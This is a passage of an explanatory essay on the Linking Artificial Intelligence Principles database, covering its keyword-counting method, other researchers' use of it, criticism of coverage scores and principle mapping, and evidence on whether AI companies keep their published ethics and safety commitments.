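# Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (LAIP): how it was received, and the criticism of mapping AI principles

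## What LAIP did and the case for comparing AI principles

AI principles are short published statements, usually itemised, of the values that should guide how people build, use and govern artificial intelligence. They multiplied between 2016 and 2018. In January 2017, a conference of researchers, ethicists and industry leaders at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Asilomar AI Principles*. Google, Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Sony published their own, as did the Japanese government, the British House of Lords and UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions. Jessica Fjeld, who led a Harvard study of these documents, told the university's Berkman Klein Center (2020) that they were coming out rapidly when the study began.

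Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (LAIP) is a database and analysis platform for comparing AI principles. Three researchers at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched it in 2018. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) sets out the method and the first results. Zeng Yi, who leads the group, is an AI researcher. His biography, *Professor Yi Zeng*, lists membership of the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI and of a UNESCO expert group. In July 2026, *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (观察者网, 2026) named him as dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). By that November he was a chair professor at Renmin University of China, according to *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”* (邢, 2026), published by the news site Guangming Online.

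LAIP was an early example of principle mapping, which means collecting many sets of AI principles and comparing them by the themes they mention. The Harvard project had a similar starting point. In *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project*, Hilligoss (2019) asked whether the documents were wildly different or alike enough to suggest that the sector was developing norms. The Harvard team then compared 36 documents and found growing agreement on eight themes, according to the summary in the Social Science Research Council's *Principled Artificial Intelligence*. Zeng's group also looked for what the documents had in common, but it was at least as interested in what each one left out.

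### How the 2018 comparison worked

Zeng and colleagues looked for texts that set out, item by item, what an organisation values in the development and use of AI. They excluded technical standards and the older tradition of rules for robots. That left 27 proposals: 13 from academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations, 4 from governments, and 10 from industry. Going by the dates in the paper's reference list, 2 appeared in 2016, 13 in 2017 and 12 in 2018.

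The collection is mixed. It includes the general principles of the IEEE, an international engineering association, three rules that the head of the Allen Institute for AI proposed in the *New York Times*, OpenAI's charter, and ten rules from Microsoft's chief executive. The researchers took only the text of the principles from each document. In most cases this meant the titles, plus any commentary needed to understand them.

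They then drew up ten topics and picked keywords for each by hand, 57 in all.

| Topic | Number of keywords | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 11 | dignity, freedom, well-being, common good |
| Collaboration | 4 | partnership, dialogue |
| Share | 5 | equity, inequality |
| Fairness | 5 | justice, bias, discrimination |
| Transparency | 7 | explainable, audit, trace |
| Privacy | 7 | personal information, notice and consent |
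| Security | 5 | cyberattack, confidential |
| Safety | 8 | verification, test, human control |
| Accountability | 2 | responsibility |
| AGI/ASI | 3 | superintelligence |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that could match people across most intellectual work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is one that would surpass them.

Different writers use different words for the same idea, so a search for these 57 terms alone would miss a lot. To widen the lists of terms, the researchers used word vectors, which are long lists of numbers that each represent a word. A program called word2vec learns these numbers from a large body of text, in this case news, and gives similar vectors to words that tend to appear in similar contexts. For example, "cooperation" and "collaboration" appear in similar contexts in the news, so their vectors are close together.

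The measure of closeness was cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The upper part of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors makes the result depend only on how closely their directions match. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0, which means no similarity. Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

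For each keyword, the computer produced a list of candidate words ranked by similarity. The researchers read down the list to the first word whose meaning was obviously different from the keyword's and discarded everything ranked below it. They therefore chose the cut-off for each keyword by judgement rather than by a fixed similarity score. They also added some phrases by hand. The examples Zeng and colleagues give are fairly modest: "collaboration" gained forms such as "collaborative" and "collaborate", and "fairness" gained "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". Even so, they found considerably more topics in the documents with the expanded lists than with the original keywords.

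The last step was the count. If any term from a topic's expanded list appeared anywhere in a proposal, the proposal covered that topic. Topic coverage is the share of the ten topics that a proposal mentions at least once:

topic coverage = (topics mentioned at least once / 10) × 100%

The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles (HAIP), one of the 13 sets in the academic and non-profit group, mention eight of the ten topics, so their topic coverage is 80%. HAIP almost certainly came from the researchers' own institute, the Institute of Automation, because the web address in their reference list belongs to it. Zeng and colleagues credit HAIP to a "HAIP Initiative" without naming any individuals or mentioning the connection.

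### What the comparison found

HAIP's 80% placed it joint seventh among the 27 proposals on topics. The researchers also ranked the proposals by how many of the keywords they used, and HAIP came sixteenth because it covered many subjects without much detail. The software company SAP's principles came tenth on keywords, with a lot of material on collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety, but joint fourteenth on topics because they appeared to miss share, accountability and AGI/ASI. The two rankings mostly agreed, with eight of the top ten on keywords also in the top ten on topics.

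In these placings, proposals that mentioned eight topics tied for seventh, and those that mentioned seven tied for fourteenth. Zeng and colleagues did not spell it out, but this means that thirteen of the 27 proposals, nearly half, mentioned at least eight of the ten topics at this level of generality. One mentioned all ten.

Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security. Governments wrote more about security, but significantly less about accountability than academia did. The researchers guessed, without data to test it, that privacy and security are sensitive subjects for companies, and that companies may talk about collaboration because they have less of it than universities do.

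The differences themselves should also be treated with caution. Ten topics and three kinds of publisher allow thirty pairwise comparisons. If the researchers tested all thirty at their 5% significance threshold, one or two apparent differences would be expected by chance alone, and they report no correction for this. The gap on accountability may well be real, but the government group contains only four documents, which is not much evidence for it.

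Most of the 27 proposals did not mention AGI or superintelligence, although anyone drafting such a list could already have found the subject in the Asilomar principles and OpenAI's charter. The gap on long-term questions therefore does not depend on comparing small groups.

### Why link the proposals

Zeng and colleagues concluded that no set of AI principles is complete, so it is a mistake to adopt one and set aside the rest. They argued for linking the sets and working towards a comprehensive framework that includes what each contributes.

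One proposal scored 100% in the paper's own count of ten topics, so the argument that no proposal is complete has to rest on content that those broad topics do not capture. The paper has better evidence here, from four documents that each cover questions the other three do not. The Montreal Declaration extends its concern to the well-being of "all sentient creatures", meaning anything able to feel. The ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence require an AI system to follow the same guidelines as the society's human members if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". The IEEE wants AI systems to stay subordinate to human judgement for the foreseeable future, without rights equal to human rights. IBM's principles assume that AI systems will not realistically become conscious, and so concentrate on how machines can extend human intelligence.

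The argument is strongest as a claim about how organisations come to write principles. Each writes from its own position. A trade union federation thinks about work, a software company about its customers' data, an AI society about its members' research. A missing topic therefore does not necessarily mean that the writers thought it unimportant. Zeng and colleagues say explicitly that low coverage may only reflect a different emphasis, so a ranking by coverage is a poor guide to which set is best. But if different writers leave out different things, the documents together cover more than any one of them, even if the organisations do not agree about everything. Comparing the documents side by side then shows what each is missing.

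The argument handles conflict less well. Two lists that omit different things can be combined, but the Japanese guidelines leave room for AI as a quasi-member of society, while the IEEE's principles require it to be subordinate. The 2018 paper treats such differences as diversity that a framework should incorporate, and gives no procedure for deciding between them. Counting shared words also cannot establish whether two organisations mean the same thing by them, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that ambiguities remained.

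They ended with three recommendations for people drafting principles:

- Academia and industry should give more weight to safety. Governments had recognised its importance, in the researchers' view, while many AI companies had not taken it seriously even though their products would bring direct risks.
- Proposals should include long-term strategy for AGI and superintelligence, so that society can prepare for the risks in advance.
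- Drafters should move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" principles, which would consider both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

The advice on AGI follows directly from the count. The advice on safety has weaker support, because the differences between publishers that the researchers describe in their text concern security, which they treat as a separate topic. The call for harmonious design does not come from the count, because harmony is not among the ten topics. The idea matches the title of HAIP and is better read as the group's own contribution to the debate, and many readers who accept the case for comparison would reject it.

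### Growth after 2018

Zeng presented the argument in November 2020 at a forum of the German Ethics Council, which advises the German government and parliament. He had also been the lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). In his slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, he counted at least 76 proposals worldwide by the end of October 2020, nearly three times the number in the 2018 paper. None covered more than 70% of what he called the "finer topics". He concluded that proposals should not compete, because they complete each other.

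The 70% figure is not directly comparable with the 2018 scores, when one proposal reached 100% and a dozen more reached at least 80%, because it uses a finer list of topics, which lowers scores almost automatically. For example, if privacy is split into consent, data protection and control over one's own data, a document that mentions only consent drops from full marks for privacy to one in three. The slides do not list the finer topics, so it is hard to judge how much of the shortfall reflects real omissions and how much reflects the way the topics were divided. Still, the finer measure suits the argument better than the ten broad topics did, because the documents differ in their details.

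Zeng also partly addressed the problem of conflict. He presented harmony as an ideal with roots in several cultures, citing Confucian thought, the Japanese concept of *wa* and the African philosophy of Ubuntu, and summed it up as "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" For global governance, he proposed finding common views and extending them, while reducing some differences and controlling others. This is more a general aim than a method, and it leaves open who would decide which differences to reduce.

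The collection kept growing. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) described LAIP as a curated database of more than 100 frameworks from governments, companies, research institutions and international organisations.

The 2018 version of the platform had two kinds of search. A user could enter a keyword to find principles that used it or a related term, or start from a paragraph to find principles with a similar meaning. The researchers stored the links between documents in a standard machine-readable format for the web. The group's introduction to the platform, also titled *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, describes side-by-side comparison by keyword, topic and paragraph. This lets someone drafting new principles see fairly quickly whether others have made a point and how they worded it.

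It is not clear whether anyone still maintains the database in 2026. The group still lists LAIP first on its *Projects* page, where the project's aims now extend to promoting AI principles and their "social and technical practices". The entry does not give the number of proposals or the date of the last update. The most recent evidence of growth is the figure Younas gave in May 2025.

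## How others used LAIP, and what counting principles can show

Other researchers used LAIP mostly to find documents. Only one of the works below built an argument on the findings of Zeng's group, and several studies of AI principles mention the project in a single line or leave it out.

### Who used LAIP, and for what

The most substantial use of LAIP as data is in *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), a review of 200 guidelines from 37 countries. The team started from two public collections, LAIP, with 90 documents, and an inventory of 167 from the non-profit organisation AlgorithmWatch. They removed duplicates, searched the web for more, and kept the documents they could read in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish. They used LAIP's documents but not its counts. Their summary of earlier work discusses three other comparisons in depth and criticises all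 three for not releasing a dataset that would let others repeat the analysis. LAIP was useful to them because its collection was open.

Younas also treated LAIP as data, but much more loosely. Younas presents the database as evidence of "deep ethical convergence" between cultures and names ten shared dimensions, including fairness, privacy, sustainability and human dignity. Younas derives these from an interpretive reading of LAIP's keyword list and gives no count of how many frameworks mention each one. Six of the ten are LAIP topics under the same name. Zeng's group chose those topics by hand, so finding them in the group's keyword list is weak evidence of what cultures share. Younas and the group that built LAIP both work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but at different institutes.

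*The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles* (Dotan, 2021), by the philosopher Ravit Dotan, compares five overviews of AI principles, including LAIP. Dotan cites LAIP's finding that different types of publisher emphasize different topics, with companies, for example, writing less about privacy and security. She takes this as a sign that the documents may reflect their publishers' interests. Her summary wrongly treats LAIP's ten topics as ten keywords. It also suggests that governments may avoid accountability because the subject is sensitive for them, but Zeng and colleagues made that guess only about companies, on privacy and security. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reprinted Dotan's comparison in its *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), so the two publications count as one use of LAIP.

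Other citations are brief. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cite LAIP as one of several earlier "meta-assessments". They explain that they designed their own search because no unified database of AI guidelines existed, and they started it from four web pages of links, none of them LAIP. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, names LAIP as one of three earlier comparisons. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), which compares AI governance in the European Union, the United States and China, describes the platform's aims in a background passage.

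Some writers who might have used LAIP used other sources. The Harvard team credited other inventories with attempting a complete dataset. *Politics by Automatic Means*, a critique of AI ethics in the workplace, points to databases from AlgorithmWatch and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. AI Ethics Lab reports in *Lab's 'Dynamics of AI Principles' featured @ Stanford's AI Index Report* that its own map of AI principles, a rival to LAIP, was featured in 2021 in Stanford's AI Index, an annual report partly for policymakers. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, reviewed 262 articles from Chinese journals and named Zeng among China's particularly influential scholars in the field, but relied on AlgorithmWatch to compare the number of guidelines in different countries.

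Zeng's personal influence on policy is easier to trace than LAIP's. In Zhu's account, which gives LAIP no role, Zeng sat on the expert group for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved, but others would not accept the terms "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind", which is a slogan of Chinese diplomacy. The text that all 193 member states adopted refers instead to "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies".

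### Different comparisons, different themes

Zeng's group was one of several that compared AI principles around 2019. They chose different documents and read them in different ways.

| Study | Documents | Method | Themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 | Keyword search with computer-expanded word lists | 10 |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Two researchers coding by hand | 11 |
| Fjeld and colleagues (Harvard) | 36 | Coding by hand | 8 |
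| Hagendorff | 22 (21 in the preprint) | Reading for issues that a text discusses in at least a paragraph | 8 that appear in at least half the documents |

These choices greatly affect the results. In Dotan's summary, privacy appears in 56% of the documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, 82% of Hagendorff's and 97% of Harvard's. Jobin and colleagues collected a wide range of documents, including national strategies and a statement on AI in radiology. Hagendorff included only documents that had proved relevant in international debate. The gap between 56% and 97% probably reflects differences in samples and coding much more than any real change in how much people cared about privacy.

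The themes differ too. Jobin and colleagues put safety and security together under non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, while LAIP counts them as two topics. Hagendorff's preprint lists more than twenty issues, and Dotan's summary keeps only the eight most common. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, an analysis of 200 guidelines, lists reliability among the three most common principles, at 78%, but none of the four studies in the table has it as a separate theme.

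Dotan concludes that a unique core of AI principles is unlikely to emerge. Anyone merging the overviews would have to decide which to include and how to combine them, and different decisions would again produce different lists. Consistent with this prediction, *Ethics of AI* (2021) later reviewed 27 studies and extracted 21 principles, about twice as many as any study in the table.

This is a good argument against a single correct list, but it does not rule out a stable overlap. Transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability (or responsibility) appear in all four studies, and these four are also the most frequent subjects in *Ethics of AI*. However, some of this agreement comes from shared documents and borrowed categories, so the studies are not independent confirmations of each other. Nine sets of principles, including Asilomar's, Google's and OpenAI's, are in the samples of Zeng, Jobin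 and Hagendorff, though sometimes in different versions. Corrêa and colleagues also began their coding with a list of principles based on earlier studies.

### What a coverage score measures

The number of categories also affects the results. In *A Guide to the Dynamics of AI Principles*, Usta, Al-Qutub and colleagues (2020) sorted the contents of about 100 documents into three core principles: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good, and ensuring justice. The share of each was similar across organisations and regions, at roughly 25–30% for autonomy, 32–34% for harm and benefit, and 36–41% for justice. Using ten topics, Zeng's group found differences between companies and governments, and one proposal that scored 100%. Using finer topics in 2020, Zeng found no proposal that scored above 70%.

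These results can all be correct at once. Broad categories hide differences, because a government code that omits accountability can still count under justice if it includes fairness or accessibility. Overlapping categories have a similar effect, because counting a principle equally under every heading brings the headings' shares closer together. For example, AI Ethics Lab's *TOOLBOX*, the online version of the three-principle map, has four headings because it separates harm from benefit, and explicability appears under all four.

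A document can get a high score for topic coverage with very little content. Suppose a company publishes a single sentence: "We build AI for humanity through collaboration, and share its benefits with fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety and accountability on the road to AGI." It contains a keyword from each of LAIP's ten topics, so its topic coverage is 100%.

Now suppose a hospital adopts a forty-page privacy code that binds staff through their contracts. The code limits how long the hospital may keep each kind of record, requires notice and consent before an AI system uses one, and compensates patients when staff break the rules. If its vocabulary stays within privacy and security, its topic coverage is 2/10, or 20%. A patient would be much better off with the hospital's code. Ranking by keywords helps only a little, since the sentence uses 10 of LAIP's 57 keywords and the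 code could use at most 12. A keyword search also doesn't account for negation, so "We accept no responsibility for fairness" would cover two topics.

The problem is milder in real documents. In Hagendorff's preprint, Microsoft's principles cover six ethical aspects in 75 words, and IBM's guide for designers and developers covers six in 4,488. The Asilomar principles cover twelve in 646 words, while the European Commission's expert group covers nine in 16,546. Hagendorff normally ignored isolated mentions, which should favour detailed texts, but counted them in documents so short that they contain nothing else.

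Zeng and colleagues warned readers about low scores, and the Harvard team likewise warned them not to treat broader coverage as better, which shows that the researchers did not misread their own numbers. But given these warnings, there is little reason to rank documents by coverage, as the LAIP paper did.

### When the same word means different things

Fjeld told the Berkman Klein Center that the new documents had some recurring vocabulary, "but how similar was it really?" Jobin and colleagues answer this in the most detail. Transparency was the most common principle they found, appearing in 73 of 84 documents, but the documents disagreed about what developers should disclose. Some wanted the source code, and others wanted the system's limitations, its use of data, or the money invested in it. On responsibility, some documents held developers accountable and others named institutions or the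 whole industry. They also disagreed about whether AI itself could be accountable in the way a person is.

The disagreement can extend to opposite policies, as in an example Corrêa and colleagues take from the Harvard study. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards accepted that AI could obtain more information about people than they had consented to share, while an Indian discussion paper called for the public to understand the technology well enough to give effective consent. Counting the documents that mention privacy would not reveal this difference.

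Zeng and colleagues discuss some of these difficulties themselves. "Race" can refer to an arms race, which belongs under collaboration, or to a person's race, which belongs under fairness. "Self-improvement" can refer to an AI system improving itself, which is a danger, or to AI researchers improving themselves, which is a duty. Neither term is among the 57 original keywords, but some of those keywords are also ambiguous. For example, "share" would match a sentence about market share.

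Their discussion of transparency raises a deeper problem, because the concept itself is ambiguous. People may want transparency so they can check whether a system's decisions are fair, or so they can trace a failure and prevent the next one. The Asilomar principles separate these as "judicial transparency" and "failure transparency", but Zeng and colleagues found that other documents usually covered only one or mixed them up. Better word lists would not solve this, because someone has to read each passage and decide which kind of transparency it calls for.

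Keyword counts can also miss agreement. When UNESCO's members rejected the word "harmony", they kept a provision that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment. A search for Zeng's original phrase would miss this provision, even though it keeps part of the idea.

Reading guidelines by hand also produces errors. Hagendorff reports that none of the guidelines in the preprint discusses a malevolent AGI or existential threats, but the sample includes the Asilomar principles, which call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". The mention is brief, but the document is also short, so it should have counted under Hagendorff's exception for short texts. LAIP's cruder method did better on this point because AGI was one of its ten topics.

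### Differences between publishers

Dotan relied on LAIP's comparison of companies, governments and academia, which is statistically the weakest part of the 2018 paper. If the groups did not differ and the thirty possible tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below about 0.0017. Zeng and colleagues report only that some differences were significant at the 0.05 level.

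Another problem with the groups is that some of their documents share a source. Two of the four government documents came from the same Japanese ministry, and the ten industry documents came from only eight organisations, because Microsoft and IBM each supplied two. The researchers used a t-test, a statistical test that in its usual form assumes independent observations, and two documents from one ministry are unlikely to be independent.

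Which organizations belong in which group is also debatable. LAIP puts the IEEE, the Partnership on AI and the Information Technology Industry Council with academia and non-profits, whereas Hagendorff classifies all three as industry. Hagendorff calls OpenAI a non-profit, but LAIP counts it as industry, noting in a footnote that it described itself as a non-profit. With groups this small, moving three or four documents could change which differences pass the test. LAIP's figures are not strong evidence that companies write less about privacy than others do, though this may well be true.

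Dotan has better evidence for a broader worry, that universal adoption of a core set would subject large populations to principles written by "a small elite". In Jobin and colleagues' sample, the United States and Britain produced 34 of the 84 documents. Neither China nor any African or South American country appears except through international bodies. LAIP's 2018 collection was also narrow, with four proposals from Japan, one from China, and the rest from organisations based in North America and Europe. Of the authors Hagendorff could identify, 37% were women. Dotan had no figures on race or religion and assumed the authors were fairly similar in those respects too.

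The imbalance extends to citations. Zhu found that 110 of the 262 Chinese articles referred to ethical guidelines. More than half of these 110 articles cited European documents, while about a quarter cited Chinese government guidelines.

Dotan objects to adopting what existing lists have in common. Zeng and colleagues' proposal partly avoids this objection because they wanted to combine what each list adds, which would preserve minority concerns. But combining documents from a narrow group of authors adds more topics than perspectives. Corrêa and colleagues improved on the earlier samples by including documents from six continents, although a wider range of countries does not mean that the people affected by AI had any say in the drafting.

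### Where counting is most useful

Counts are better evidence of what documents omit than of what they agree on. The word "fairness" could mean many things in a document, but a document that never uses any word related to the environment is unlikely to contain a serious commitment on energy use. Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in only 14 of 84 documents and solidarity in 6. In *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, children's rights appear in 6% of guidelines and labour rights in 19.5%. The low count for sustainability is also evidence against Younas's claim that cultures converge on it.

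Finding an omission this way still depends on someone thinking to look for it. None of LAIP's ten topics or 57 keywords covers the environment, so the 2018 count could not have found that gap. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics* partly solves this problem by adding a topic model to its 17 predefined principles. A topic model is software that groups texts by similarity without a fixed list of themes, so it can pick up subjects the researchers did not choose in advance.

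## Whether principles change what developers do

A company could publish complete principles with every term defined and still build the systems it would have built without them. Researchers use the term "principles-to-practice gap" for the difference between stated principles and what organisations and their AI systems do. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that this gap would be hard to close because AI development lacks the institutions that make principles work in medicine.

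Mittelstadt was not replying to LAIP, which is not among his 83 references. His evidence that AI principles had converged came from other overviews, including the one by Jobin and colleagues. He criticises relying on principles to govern AI, which means expecting developers to behave well once enough organisations have agreed on what good behaviour is. Someone could accept his whole argument and still use LAIP to compare documents. But the argument is a reason to expect little from the comprehensive framework that Zeng's group hoped for, unless something else makes developers follow it.

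### The comparison with medicine

Many AI principles resemble those of principlism, an approach in medical ethics that reasons from four general principles: respect autonomy, do good, avoid harm, and be just. The four have no fixed order of importance. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would probably save her life, respect for autonomy favours accepting her decision, while doing good favours the transfusion. Her doctors have to specify what each principle requires in this case, for example by checking that she understands the risk, and then balance the principles against each other.

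Mittelstadt thinks principlism has greatly influenced medicine, though not with complete success, and that it depends on four things AI development lacks. One is a common aim. Doctors broadly share the goal of promoting the patient's health, and they owe patients fiduciary duties, legal duties to act in a client's best interests. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of the people a system assesses, such as defendants or insurance customers. Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals and drug companies also need money, but he argues that strict regulation stops them from putting it ahead of patients' well-being.

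Medicine also has a long professional history, in which failures led to more specific rules. Nazi doctors' experiments led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee syphilis study, led to the Belmont Report of 1978. The American Medical Association has revised its code many times since 1847, and the profession has come to give more weight to patients' autonomy. AI developers come from many disciplines with different norms. They may never meet the people their systems harm, and often nobody can trace a failure to one person's decision.

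The third gap is in methods for putting principles into practice. Doctors rarely reason directly from the four principles when treating patients. They rely on hospital policies, ethics committees and precedents from similar cases, which the profession has tested and revised. AI had some methods for bringing values into engineering, such as Value-Sensitive Design, but researchers had tried these mostly in universities. These methods also ensured only that a team discussed values, and could not "inject" a value into the finished system.

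Doctors are accountable to people outside their workplace. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the licence to practise. Professional bodies in computing can expel a member, but in most countries an expelled software engineer can keep working.

### Why agreement on fairness settles so little

Mittelstadt calls fairness an essentially contested concept, one whose meaning reasonable people dispute because their moral and political views differ.

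Suppose two banks promise that their lending systems will be fair. Each has 100 applicants from group A, 60 of whom would repay, and 100 from group B, 30 of whom would repay. For simplicity, assume both systems predict repayment perfectly.

The first bank defines fairness as giving everyone who would repay the same chance of a loan, so it approves 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. The second bank defines fairness as approving the same share of each group, perhaps because past discrimination explains why fewer people in group B can repay. It also makes 90 loans, but 45 to each group, so it must turn away 15 people in group A who would have repaid and lend to 15 in group B who will default. A reliable applicant from group A has a 75% chance of a loan, compared with 100% for one from group B.

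Each bank's system is unfair by the other bank's definition, and better predictions would not help because both systems already predict perfectly. The banks agree that lending should be fair, but that gives neither a reason to adopt the other's rule.

This is why Mittelstadt argues that consensus on a principle does not justify the rules people derive from it. Developers have to turn the principle into more specific norms, and the norms into technical requirements. Each step involves a choice that people who accepted the principle might reject, so each step needs its own justification. This seems the strongest part of his argument, since it would hold even if the comparison with medicine failed. But agreement on fairness still rules out some systems, since neither bank could defend rejecting everyone in group B.

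### What Mittelstadt recommended

Mittelstadt made five recommendations:

1. Define how principles are supposed to have an effect, with binding accountability structures, documentation and independent audits.
2. Support "bottom-up" work inside companies, where case studies of real products can set precedents.
3. License the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as facial recognition for policing.
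4. Examine the ethics of organisations and their business models as well as the conduct of individual professionals.
5. Treat ethics as a continuing process, since technical fixes cannot settle old political disagreements.

Licensing individuals is somewhat at odds with his view that employers constrain what individuals can do. A licence might still help, because an engineer who could lose it would have a good reason to refuse an instruction. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019), he also suggested the simpler change of involving more ethicists and social scientists in development teams.

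### Evidence on codes of ethics

The most direct experiment tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical dilemmas. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers showed about half of them the ACM code and told them it was the backbone of the company's culture. They told the control group only that the backbone was strong ethical standards.

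Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner during official tests. Judging by the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics would have built the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

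This evidence is weaker than it may look. The sample was modest, and the uncertainty on the Volkswagen comparison is about 19 percentage points in either direction, so the code could have had a fairly large effect that the study missed. Participants also said what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. The control group had heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one and did not test whether having any principles is better than having none.

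Another result fits Mittelstadt's case for precedents. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have built the software. Students who didn't mention the scandal were significantly more willing to build it. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, teaching developers about specific scandals seems worth testing.

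Research on codes of ethics in other workplaces is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt relies on a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*. In his summary, having a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour by itself, and codes work only when organisations embed them in their culture and enforce them. The later study *Good apples in good barrels* cautions that the finding on enforcement comes from a limited number of studies. Lack of enforcement is still a plausible explanation of the ACM result, because nobody in the experiment faced any consequence for ignoring the code.

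### Whether AI companies keep their promises

Companies have since made commitments that are more specific than most AI principles, and so easier to check. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple, which had signed last, to 83% for OpenAI.

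A low score means the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept its commitments. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, so a company could score low without breaking its word. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, but some of them mostly don't develop models, and others may have withheld details for security reasons. Some high scores are also misleading, because several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio when they made no models that produce either.

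Vague wording caused problems here too. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. That encryption also protects privacy, which was part of the same commitment.

It is easier to verify that a developer has published a document than that it has changed what it does. Twenty companies signed commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which included publishing a safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Eight had not published one by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The twelve that had, listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

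Those twelve frameworks are not very specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored them in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall was avoidable.

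These scores rate documents and are weak evidence of conduct. A careless company that makes detailed promises could outscore a careful one that publishes little. Stelling and colleagues note, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

Companies can also change their promises. *Silent Revision* (Louis Yiven Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, Google DeepMind dropped the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. When companies published an account of their changes, readers could not fully identify 64% of the changes from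 that account.

The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. If these are included, just under half of all the changes were weakenings. That is less alarming, although a new commitment does not necessarily make up for a lost one. Language models did much of the coding, and no other person checked it independently.

Other assessments reached similar conclusions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors and criticizes these companies, accuses them of breaking their frameworks in *AI companies are testing the limits of their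 own safety commitments*. It alleges, for instance, that OpenAI evaded its own rules on misalignment safeguards when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

The evidence supports the claim that many companies keep voluntary promises partially and revise them when they like. It does not establish that the promises have no effect, because none of this work shows what the companies would have done without them.

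### The case for principles

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) argues that AI principles are meaningless because companies can define the terms to suit themselves, isolated because the industry and its training largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. Munn cites, for example, a review council that Google announced in 2019, which would have had no power to veto a project. Munn also argues that principles take money and attention from better approaches, such as auditing.

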